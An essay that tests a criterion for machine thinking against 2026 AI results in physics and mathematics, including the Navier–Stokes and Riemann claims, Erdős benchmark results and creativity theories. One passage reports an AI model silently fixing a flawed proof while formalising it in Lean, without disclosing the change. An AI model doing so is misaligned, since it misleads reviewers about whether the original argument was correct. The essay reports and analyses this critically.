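Altman's example has not been purely hypothetical since 25 November 2026, when the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted the preprint *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). He works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), and he worked with the company's model GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens (the word fragments such models process). He claims to recover Einstein's equations as an approximation and to reproduce the accepted formula for black hole entropy.

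Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a different approach to gravity, isn't persuaded. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, proposed three checks for any candidate theory and applied them to this one:

- A theory should give the right black-hole entropy by counting the hole's microscopic states. Chandrasekaran instead uses an older argument that involves no counting, and Oppenheim thinks part of it is circular.
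- A theory should have the central symmetry of general relativity, which means roughly that physical results don't depend on how anyone labels points in space and time. The preprint includes this as an axiom, without a proof that any theory satisfies all the axioms together.
- A theory should turn into general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. Chandrasekaran's argument for this relies on a mathematical object that he never constructs.

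Oppenheim also had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of approach. They found 21, of which the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention seven. He hasn't checked all of the agents' work, and he has a rival theory. But his three objections are specific enough for other physicists to check, and if they hold, the preprint isn't yet a better explanation of anything.

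Even a flawless derivation wouldn't settle whether the theory is true. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have sophisticated frameworks, such as string theory, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. On this view, no one could confirm that GPT-8 "really did solve it," as Altman puts it, just by reading its answer, however good, and confirmation might take decades.

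A test of thinking doesn't have to wait for observations to confirm the theory. General relativity implied that starlight passing the Sun should bend by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. If they had found the Newtonian amount instead, Einstein would have been wrong, but he would still have been thinking. Newton's own theory of gravity is false, strictly speaking. The first clause of the criterion requires a theory that explains the existing evidence better than its rivals and survives serious criticism.

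### Training a model on the past

If the test uses a discovery people have already made, the examiners know the right answer in advance, but they have to make sure that the system doesn't have access to it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind in February 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as suggesting that developers train a model with a knowledge cut-off of 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The examiners hold the training texts fixed, and the model passes if it produces the theory, presumably with a derivation that physicists accept.

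The simplest version of this test is to tell a modern model to forget everything that happened after a cut-off date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces an instruction telling a model that its memory ends on the last day of the year before the cut-off and that it has never learned about anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when it is only indirectly relevant to the question. For example, a modern model told to answer as if it were 1913 might avoid mentioning the First World War but still advise against opening a hotel in Ypres, because its training data covers the town's destruction in the war.

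Several developers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. Talkie, released in April 2026, is one of the largest, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Its makers used older software to convert scanned pages to text, because modern AI models that read images can insert present-day facts into historical documents. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, since its texts include 15 years of writing about general relativity, but its makers want to see whether models like it can anticipate later discoveries.

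*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has a more suitable cut-off date. Its developers checked for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how probable the model rated each event and asked it questions about them. A correct answer about something after 1913 suggests that later text got into the training data. The probabilities began to fall around the cut-off, as they should. However, a modern model both selected the events and marked the answers, so the check favours events that modern models know about. The check also looks for leaked events, but a leaked idea would ruin the Einstein test, for example a paragraph about curved space in a later editor's preface to an old book.

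A developer named Hla has come closest to testing whether a model can make discoveries in physics. AI Productivity reports that Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, filtering out references to later physics. Hla trained it further on about 2,600 old physics texts and 53,000 question-and-answer pairs, then gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory. According to its description, a later version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, also received rewards for its reasoning about physics.

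Modern knowledge can also get in through rewards. If the grader knows modern physics, each mark gives the model a small hint. The same thing happens if an examiner collects a million answers and picks the one that resembles general relativity. That choice supplies about 20 bits of information, as much as the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The examiner has also done all the criticism that Deutsch's theory requires a thinker to do.

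A model could also pass because its training texts contained most of the answer. In a 1911 paper, Einstein argued that gravity bends light and predicted a deflection of about 0.83 arcseconds for light passing the Sun, roughly half the value he reached in 1915. A model that gave the 1911 figure might only have read the paper. The 1915 figure would be better evidence, but a model could easily guess it by doubling the earlier one. Examiners should also ask for the derivation and for the 43 arcseconds per century that Newtonian gravity leaves unexplained in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

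Failure would show even less. Einstein wrote that paper in German, and some of the mathematics he needed was available mainly in German, French and Italian, so a model trained only on English would lack material that he had. The models are also small. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* gives an early estimate that Talkie's developers could find more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Nearly all of the thousands of physicists who had access to the same journals as Einstein in 1911 would also have failed.

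### Extracting a new ability

In 2025, George Mappouras proposed a more general procedure called Turing Test 2.0. He explains in Mind Matters News' *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI* that examiners first find something a system can't do, then check that it already has enough information to work out how. The system passes if it acquires the ability without being given any further information.

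His example is an image generator that can describe a clock showing 6:30 but can't draw one. Photographs of watches nearly always show 10:10, so it draws that instead. Drawing the correct time requires very little information. At $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, the hour hand belongs at $30h + 0.5m$ degrees clockwise from the top and the minute hand at $6m$ degrees, so at 6:30 they belong at 195 and 180 degrees. The generator passes if it puts the hands there and does equally well with other times it has never seen.

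Mappouras acknowledges that developers can fix this failure by adding more pictures of clocks, and that the generator's success then shows nothing. He therefore suggests harder versions. In the single-discipline test, developers train a model only on the physics of Newton's time and look for any later advance, however small. This is easier to pass than a test that demands general relativity. He also proposes a generational test, modelled on how people teach their children, who then add their own inventions.

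Mappouras complains that the Lovelace Test doesn't specify how much information a system can have before its result counts as explained, but his own test has much the same problem. Suppose a computer can't play chess but holds a compressed copy of a chess program. It unpacks the file, without receiving any new information, and then plays better than any human. It has extracted a new ability from information it already had without thinking.

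He could answer that the ability to play chess was already in the file. That seems right, but the examiners need to say how much work separates information that already contains an ability from information that merely makes it possible. It is plainly more than an hour of unpacking and no more than the eight years Einstein spent getting from his first ideas about gravity to general relativity. The difference can't be time alone, because a slow enough computer could take eight years to unpack a file.

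Thinkers can fail Mappouras's test too. Someone who has memorised a French dictionary and grammar has most of the information she needs to speak French, but she could think hard about it for a month and still be unable to hold a conversation.

### A machine that studies its own world

In *We need a new Turing test*, the logician and AI entrepreneur Dimitris Tsementzis (2026) suggests that an AI should have to form a theory of the machine it runs on. He takes the idea from *Non Serviam*, a story by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which a scientist studies conscious beings who live inside a computer and experience the limits of its hardware as laws of physics.

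His example is the "speed of thought", the shortest time the system needs to produce its next token after an input of, say, ten tokens. The examiners withhold the hardware's specifications, any timers and all human help beyond an initial instruction. The system explores its own responses, forms a theory, runs experiments and reports the result. To pass, its result must match measurements on the real hardware, and it must succeed on many different machines.

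Without a timer, the system can't measure the answer in seconds, but it can compare one process with another. If a machine takes 40 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per input token, a ten-token question takes 41 milliseconds and a 1,000-token question takes 140. The system can run both kinds side by side on separate processors and count about 341 short questions in the time it takes to complete 100 long ones.

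The system now needs a conjecture. If the time rises in proportion to the length of the input, the count implies that the fixed part equals the time for reading 400 tokens. If the time rises with the square of the length, a different fixed part fits the count equally well. For inputs of 2,000 tokens, the first theory predicts about 585 short questions for every 100 long ones, and the second predicts about 1,066. The system runs the experiment, counts 585 and drops the second theory.

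If the examiners move the system to a machine that is twice as fast at everything, these counts stay the same. Tsementzis should therefore accept a ratio as the answer or allow the system a clock.

Although the example follows Deutsch's steps closely, a short script could still pass, because its programmer would supply the two formulas and the script would only have to count and compare. Deutsch similarly argues that Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, can choose among existing guesses but can't produce a new one. A language model is harder to judge than the script because its training texts probably include explanations of computers like its own, and withholding the specifications of one machine doesn't remove that knowledge.

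People would do badly at this test. They had been thinking for a very long time before Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal in 1850, using laboratory instruments and a frog's leg. Aristotle, who had only introspection and dissection, believed that the brain cooled the blood.

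## Mathematics and biology done by AI in 2026: who made the discovery

Altman could simply stipulate that GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity. Real discoveries have messier histories, and by late 2026 there were enough of them to try the criterion on. Five questions are worth asking about each:

1. Was the result new, and to whom?
2. Who chose the problem?
3. What did people supply along the way?
4. Who checked the result?
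5. What changed because of it?

The clearest cases come from mathematics, where people can check a result more conclusively than in almost any other field.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and more than half are unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) made a test for AI models from 68 of the problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

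The models had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the model or even understand its argument. People only have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

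Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt each per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

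| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, because most of the money went on failures. Astra solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts, but it solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, which makes luck a poor explanation.

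Credit for the five results is unusually clear. Erdős posed the problems and Bloom selected them, but nobody gave Astra a mathematical hint. It had no internet access, only software tools and a collection of papers dated up to 2022. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every model Epoch has tested has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had published a solution to any of the problems. A forgotten paper might still contain a solution, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had found these results before.

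The score probably understates what the models can do, because they had to write out every detail in Lean, and a model could solve a problem but run out of money before it finished writing the proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Epoch AI reports that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

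By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems. OpenAI had solved many of them in a single release that month.

### What companies announce

Epoch published its failures along with its successes, which companies rarely do. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of Astra had produced on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

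The missing number matters a great deal for predicting how Astra will do on the next problem. It matters less for the criterion, because failing at 990 problems doesn't undo a mathematician's solutions to ten others.

A more serious complaint is that the results may be less new than OpenAI implied. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. The theorems may still be new, but part of the credit for them belongs to the mathematicians who had those ideas.

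The October release that solved many of the Erdős problems contained over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI. Software can check a proof written in Lean, but people still have to do the hard work of reading the papers to learn anything from them. Mathematicians complain that AI companies have flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

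The same article covers three further claims, from 26 October. OpenAI says its AI proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible. OpenAI also claims a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast algorithms can solve a certain kind of problem. It published both arguments, and experts have begun to work through them. The third claim is that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. OpenAI has withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether they believe it. Until other people can read it, they have little reason to count it as knowledge.

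### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (how thick it is) and $f$ any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup).

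In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement allows four solutions, labelled A to D. A and B are proofs that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D are examples of a blowup, and they allow a smooth outside force.

Without that last requirement, a blowup would be easy to construct. One could choose a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the equation for the $f$ that produces it, but $f$ would usually become infinite too. It is hard to make the other terms grow without limit while cancelling so precisely that the leftover force stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims to do this with a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand.

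The Clay Institute had posed the problem, but OpenAI's staff decided when and how to attack it. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. They also tried easier problems, and about 100 agents surprised them by finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others.

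A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

OpenAI's account describes people doing a lot of managing but doesn't mention any mathematical ideas from them. But the central strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built solutions from infinitely many layers that are each well behaved but blow up in combination. By 2023 they had used this to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, though the combined force wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on theirs. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay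 Institute's statement of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

So the agents seem to have supplied the missing step in a programme that humans had devised. That is a smaller achievement than inventing the programme, but mathematicians often become famous for it. The step also looks unpredictable in the relevant sense, since neither OpenAI's staff nor the two people who knew the method best could take it themselves. Córdoba told Scientific American, "We're a little bit in shock".

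Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, may have contributed too, though this is disputed. They had been extending the same programme using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a blowup result for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method.

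OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour that prompted its effort was about the pair, and recognises their priority on the Euler problem with a force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that its own Euler result differs because it needs no force. In its post, OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes a stronger denial, based on an internal investigation, that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". OpenAI owns the training records that could settle the matter, so outsiders can do little more than compare the proofs.

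Even a rumour helps, because people search harder for a solution when they think one exists. The rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes was wrong, but it still helped.

The proof has changed mathematics much more than anything outside it. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the blowup has no immediate practical consequences. The effect may also be small by the definition used here, because others were close behind. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were also using AI, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. Zero is a smooth force, so their result would also answer the version of the problem that OpenAI solved. Nobody else can fully check it yet, because they haven't released a file of numerical data that a key step needs. If it holds up, OpenAI's agents brought the answer forward by about eleven weeks.

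### What the Lean version proves

A Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, because it equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code worked might conclude that the original argument was correct.

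They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step in the paper undoes a derivative taken in a slanted direction. To control the first $m$ derivatives of the answer, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorem uses $m+5$. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't verify the paper's claim.

This gap looks harmless. The paper's version needs the sum of $(1+|k|)^{-3}$ over all pairs of whole numbers $k$ to be finite. The number of pairs at distance about $r$ from zero grows in proportion to $r$, so the sum behaves like that of $1/r^2$, which is finite. The function also has infinitely many derivatives, so the Lean proof can use one more. Elsewhere, though, the two versions reach different bounds by substantially different arguments, and Bastounis and colleagues couldn't easily compare them.

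They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They conclude that mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its prize rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). It noted that OpenAI is the paper's only named author, although the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

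By late November, the theorem was about as secure as an unreviewed result can be. The paper's explanation of why the theorem holds was less secure, and Deutsch would look at that explanation first.

### A proof that nobody has read

The gap between proof and explanation is much wider for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If they do, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from the standard estimate of how common they are. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and said the work had also produced more than 250,000 pages of text, which he hasn't published.

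According to Hindustan Times, two organisations that support Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Four days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code states the right problem. The two organisations had explicitly confirmed this in their certificate, which the later article seems to have overlooked.

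Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense.

The mathematician Frank Calegari defended Alpöge using his colleague Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In Calegari's description, Alpöge found the book with the proof in it and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it. The image makes finding the book sound easier than it is. A catalogue number that picks out one book has to be about as long as the book itself, so finding the right book is as hard as writing it. Alpöge himself says that Claude did much of the finding.

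Almost no mathematician had doubted the hypothesis, and many had published theorems that assumed it. The proof makes those theorems secure, which is a real effect, but it hasn't yet produced the new ideas mathematicians hoped for. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford told the New York Times. The proof is new knowledge under the criterion's first clause, but nobody has yet extracted any explanatory knowledge it may contain.

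### Discoveries that software can't check

Biologists can't verify a discovery about an enzyme with software the way mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, so they have less evidence to use when two groups describe the same discovery differently. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover an enzyme, and a university laboratory might reply that it had already studied the enzyme for years and told the model what it knew. Hindustan Times says that software also can't certify an answer that nobody can explain in medicine or materials science.

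Both statements could be true, because the company claims only that its model helped. If the laboratory already understood the enzyme, the result was new only to the public, and the model didn't create any knowledge that the laboratory gave it. But years of work could also mean that the laboratory had most of the pieces and couldn't fit them together. Doing so would then be a real contribution, and perhaps the hardest one. The best evidence would be the laboratory's dated notes and its messages to the model, because anything correct in the model's answers that appears in neither is probably the model's own.

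Researchers can separate human and machine contributions more easily if they plan for it. They could give AI agents the questions from their own unpublished work, so that the agents have no published answers to copy, and then judge whether the agents' conclusions hold up. If the agents write and run all the code but reach bad conclusions, their weakness is in research rather than programming.

People would still choose the questions, so they would keep that part of the credit even if the agents succeeded. The researchers would also have their own answers, which might make them judge the agents' answers harshly. It would be fairer for outsiders to judge both sets of results without knowing which came from the agents.

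### Does a discoverer have to intend the discovery?

Some philosophers would deny that any of these systems discovered anything creatively, however good the results. Brainard, for example, holds that creativity has to be intentional. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls this the Intentional Agency Condition. Its usual form requires a creative agent to act on goals that it consciously represents and desires.

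The best argument for the condition comes from accidents. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. Nobody would call that person creative. Defenders of the condition add that calling someone creative is praise, and that we don't praise people for what they aren't responsible for.

Pearson and colleagues reply that authors and experts increasingly call AI creative even though it lacks conscious intentions. They counted phrases in Google's collection of books and a large collection of online news, both up to 2022, using phrases such as "creative painter" for comparison. In the books, use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017.

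This is weak evidence. People wrote far more about AI in general after 2017, so the phrase would have become more common even if the share of authors who thought AI creative had stayed the same. The team admits that some uses may come from people denying that AI can be creative. Even if everyone called AI creative, they could be mistaken.

Their positive proposal, that creativity is an ability, is more useful. Having this ability depends on being organised in a way that could produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. Intentions matter because they are good evidence of the ability, but other evidence can also show it. The paint-spiller lacks the ability, since a second stumble would almost certainly make a mess.

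OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system does well by this standard. It also solved the Euler problem, and its agents steered towards a proof through millions of messages and many failed approaches. Steering of this kind counts as having a goal in the sense used here, and it rules out an accident whether or not the agents were conscious. A defender of the intentional condition could say that the relevant intentions belonged to OpenAI's staff. The staff did want a proof, but nobody thinks the Clay Institute was creative because it wanted one too and had offered $1 million for it.

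It is less clear what had the ability to find the proof, because finding it took thousands of copies of the model, a way for them to communicate, and people who moved ideas between groups. OpenAI could test whether the agents succeed when left alone with the problem statement. If they did, crediting the system would be much easier.

Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, offers a more detailed way to divide the credit. On this account, creativity is a repeated cycle of noticing what is wrong with a situation, changing something, observing the consequences and redefining the problem. Zeng sets ten requirements, which a machine can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

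- representing its environment
- selecting the part that matters
- identifying a conflict, meaning anything that blocks a workable result
- being able to intervene
- observing the consequences
- updating its knowledge and its environment
- redefining the scope of the problem
- building a large structure out of local steps
- letting values guide what it attends to
- living alongside people in a way that preserves their agency

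The agents plausibly met several of these. The conflict was that a blowup usually requires a force that isn't smooth. The agents tried constructions, ran code and shared what they learned. But people made the largest change of scope, when the Euler result led OpenAI's staff to drop the other Millennium problems and concentrate on this one. People also decided that the problem was worth millions of dollars of computing.

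Zeng's last two requirements don't seem to bear on whether something is creative. A chemist who works alone and invents a new poison gas has terrible values and does nothing for anyone's agency, but the invention may still be highly creative. Zeng would answer that ethics is part of the creative process and can't be added afterwards. That may be good advice for people who build such machines, but by that standard the Navier–Stokes system would be less creative if its owners had meant to use the proof to hurt someone, even if the agents had written the same proof.

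## Oxygen-producing bacteria and Gregor Mendel: effects without thought, thought without effects

The AI results of 2026 have so far changed mathematics and little else, which raises the question of how much weight the criterion's third clause deserves. Two much older cases, oxygen-producing bacteria and Gregor Mendel, help answer it.

For about the first two billion years of the Earth's history, the air contained hardly any oxygen. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, gave off oxygen as waste, and about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the atmosphere. Oxygen now makes up 21% of the air, and without it there would be no people and no fire. Hardly any human act has changed the planet as much. Since cyanobacteria don't think, a large effect isn't enough to show that something thinks.

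Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled ones. All the offspring had round seeds, but when those plants fertilised themselves, some of their seeds were wrinkled. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained that a plant has two copies of each hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random, and that a seed is wrinkled only if both its copies are the wrinkled kind. The chance of that is ½ × ½, or one in four.

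Mendel published his findings in 1866. Biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns got similar results and came across his paper. Mendel had died in 1884, so nothing that happened in 1900 could have improved his thinking. Thinking therefore doesn't require a realised effect either.

The investor Naval (2023) claims in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the physicist, that the effects of a real artificial general intelligence would be "unmistakable and impossible to hide". But if a machine had written Mendel's paper and posted it where nobody looked, the effects would have been easy to miss.

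If the clause required only the capacity for large effects, Mendel would pass as long as his work could have changed biology once people read it. It probably could have, though biologists in 1866 knew almost nothing about chromosomes and might not have known how to use it. This version of the clause is much harder to apply, because examiners would have to estimate what people would have done with a paper they didn't read.

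### Effects that come about through knowledge

Naval's version of the criterion requires something to create new knowledge and have a human-sized effect on its environment "through this knowledge". Without the last three words, a system could meet the two requirements separately. For example, a mathematician who proved a dull theorem and then burned down a forest with a cigarette would meet both, even though the theorem had nothing to do with the fire.

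A single cyanobacterium fails the repaired criterion because it inherited the instructions for splitting water. Those instructions first arose through natural selection. Mutations randomly altered the genes of vast numbers of bacteria, and the bacteria with useful alterations left more descendants. The resulting information was new to history and useful to the bacteria, and it enabled them to fill the air with oxygen. A biochemist who had studied their ancestors probably couldn't have foreseen this. Natural selection therefore satisfies all three clauses, but hardly anyone believes that it thinks.

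Limiting the criterion to computers doesn't remove the problem, because programmers can run a version of natural selection on a computer. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by a program that varied its designs at random and kept the best ones.

If blind processes count as creating knowledge, it is hard to say which processes don't. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that learning and memory occur in any system that forms lasting structures in response to input, even a fluid that carves a pattern into a solid surface. He guesses that there is no general definition of intelligence, and that any workable definition will depend on rather specific details of human intelligence. A river that cuts its own bed poses little threat to the criterion, since the shape of the bed isn't correct or useful information for the river. Natural selection poses a more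 serious threat, because organisms depend on their genes.

Deutsch agrees that natural selection creates knowledge, but he thinks it has a limit that human thought doesn't. He told Naval that evolution has no foresight and can't notice a problem and guess at a solution, so every step has to leave an organism that can survive. Bombardier beetles could gradually evolve to squirt boiling water at their enemies, because even cold water is a slight deterrent and warmer water is a better one. But no species except humans makes campfires, although many would have benefited, because a partly working campfire is useless. Unlike natural selection, a person can have explanatory knowledge, an idea of why the finished thing would work, so she can keep going through a long series of useless attempts.

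The trouble is that a program can also pass through useless steps without explaining anything. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, sometimes accepts a worse design at random so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. Deutsch could answer that the program wanders into bad designs by chance, whereas a person puts up with them for a reason. That is a fair answer, but examiners then have to find out whether there was a reason, and neither the finished product nor its effects will tell them. (The campfire may be a poor example anyway, since an animal that can't light a fire could still benefit from keeping a natural one alive.)

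### Counting failures

Natural selection also fails far more often than Mendel did before it finds a solution. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose measuring intelligence by the number of failures before a success. They first called their method the Intelligence Test and later the Survival Game. They imagine members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer a question. Any member that gets it wrong vanishes, and the species passes as soon as one gets it right.

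The number of failures, $x$, varies from problem to problem. Zhan and colleagues therefore sort systems by the average of $x$, by its variance (a measure of how widely it is spread), and by how quickly the probability of $x$ failures, $P(x)$, falls as $x$ grows:

| Level | Average | Variance | $P(x)$ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | more slowly than $x^{-2}$ |
| Capable | finite | infinite | faster than $x^{-2}$ but more slowly than $x^{-3}$ |
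| Autonomous | finite | finite | faster than $x^{-3}$ |

The thresholds come from adding up infinite series. If $P(x)$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, the average is a sum of terms proportional to $x^{1-\alpha}$, which is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. The variance involves $x^{2-\alpha}$, so it is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3. Zhan and colleagues compare a system at the Limited level to someone blindly trying every possibility. A system at the Autonomous level can reliably find answers without supervision.

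These conditions don't separate blind trial from insight very well. Someone who rolls a die until it shows a six fails five times on average, with a variance of 30. Both numbers are finite, which would put the die at the Autonomous level. Zhan and colleagues avoid such results by treating a failure count as infinite if it is close to the number of tries an exhaustive search would need, and five failures is close to the six faces of a die. But then the comparison with exhaustive search is what separates blind trial from insight, and the convergence conditions add little.

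An infinite average doesn't prove blindness either. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that when a language model attempts one problem repeatedly, its chance of failing every time falls exponentially. Averaged over many problems of different difficulty, failure can fall much more slowly. Suppose a system never learns from its failures, and its chance $p$ of solving a problem on each try is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its probability of failing exactly $x$ times is

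$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)^x\,dp = \frac{1}{(x+1)(x+2)}$$

For large $x$ this is close to $x^{-2}$, so a few very hard problems are enough to make the average infinite. The system is therefore no better than Limited, even though it solves half of all problems on the first try.

In the experiments, a simple program for reading handwritten digits was rated Limited, and a network better suited to images approached Autonomous. Image recognition, web search, product recommendation and most language tasks were also rated Limited, though coding and competition mathematics came close to Capable. Extrapolating from language models with up to 72 billion parameters, Zhan and colleagues estimated that reaching the Autonomous level in general language would take $10^{26}$ parameters and 70 years of improvement in computer chips.

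These results are now mainly of historical interest. The same extrapolation put the Autonomous level in mathematics about 30 years away, but AI systems were settling open Erdős problems the following year, though not reliably. The language models also never really attempted longer answers. Instead, Zhan and colleagues gave a model the beginning of an answer written by a person and counted how many words it ranked above the person's next word. A model that would have begun a correct proof with "Let" could be counted as failing several times because the person had written "Suppose".

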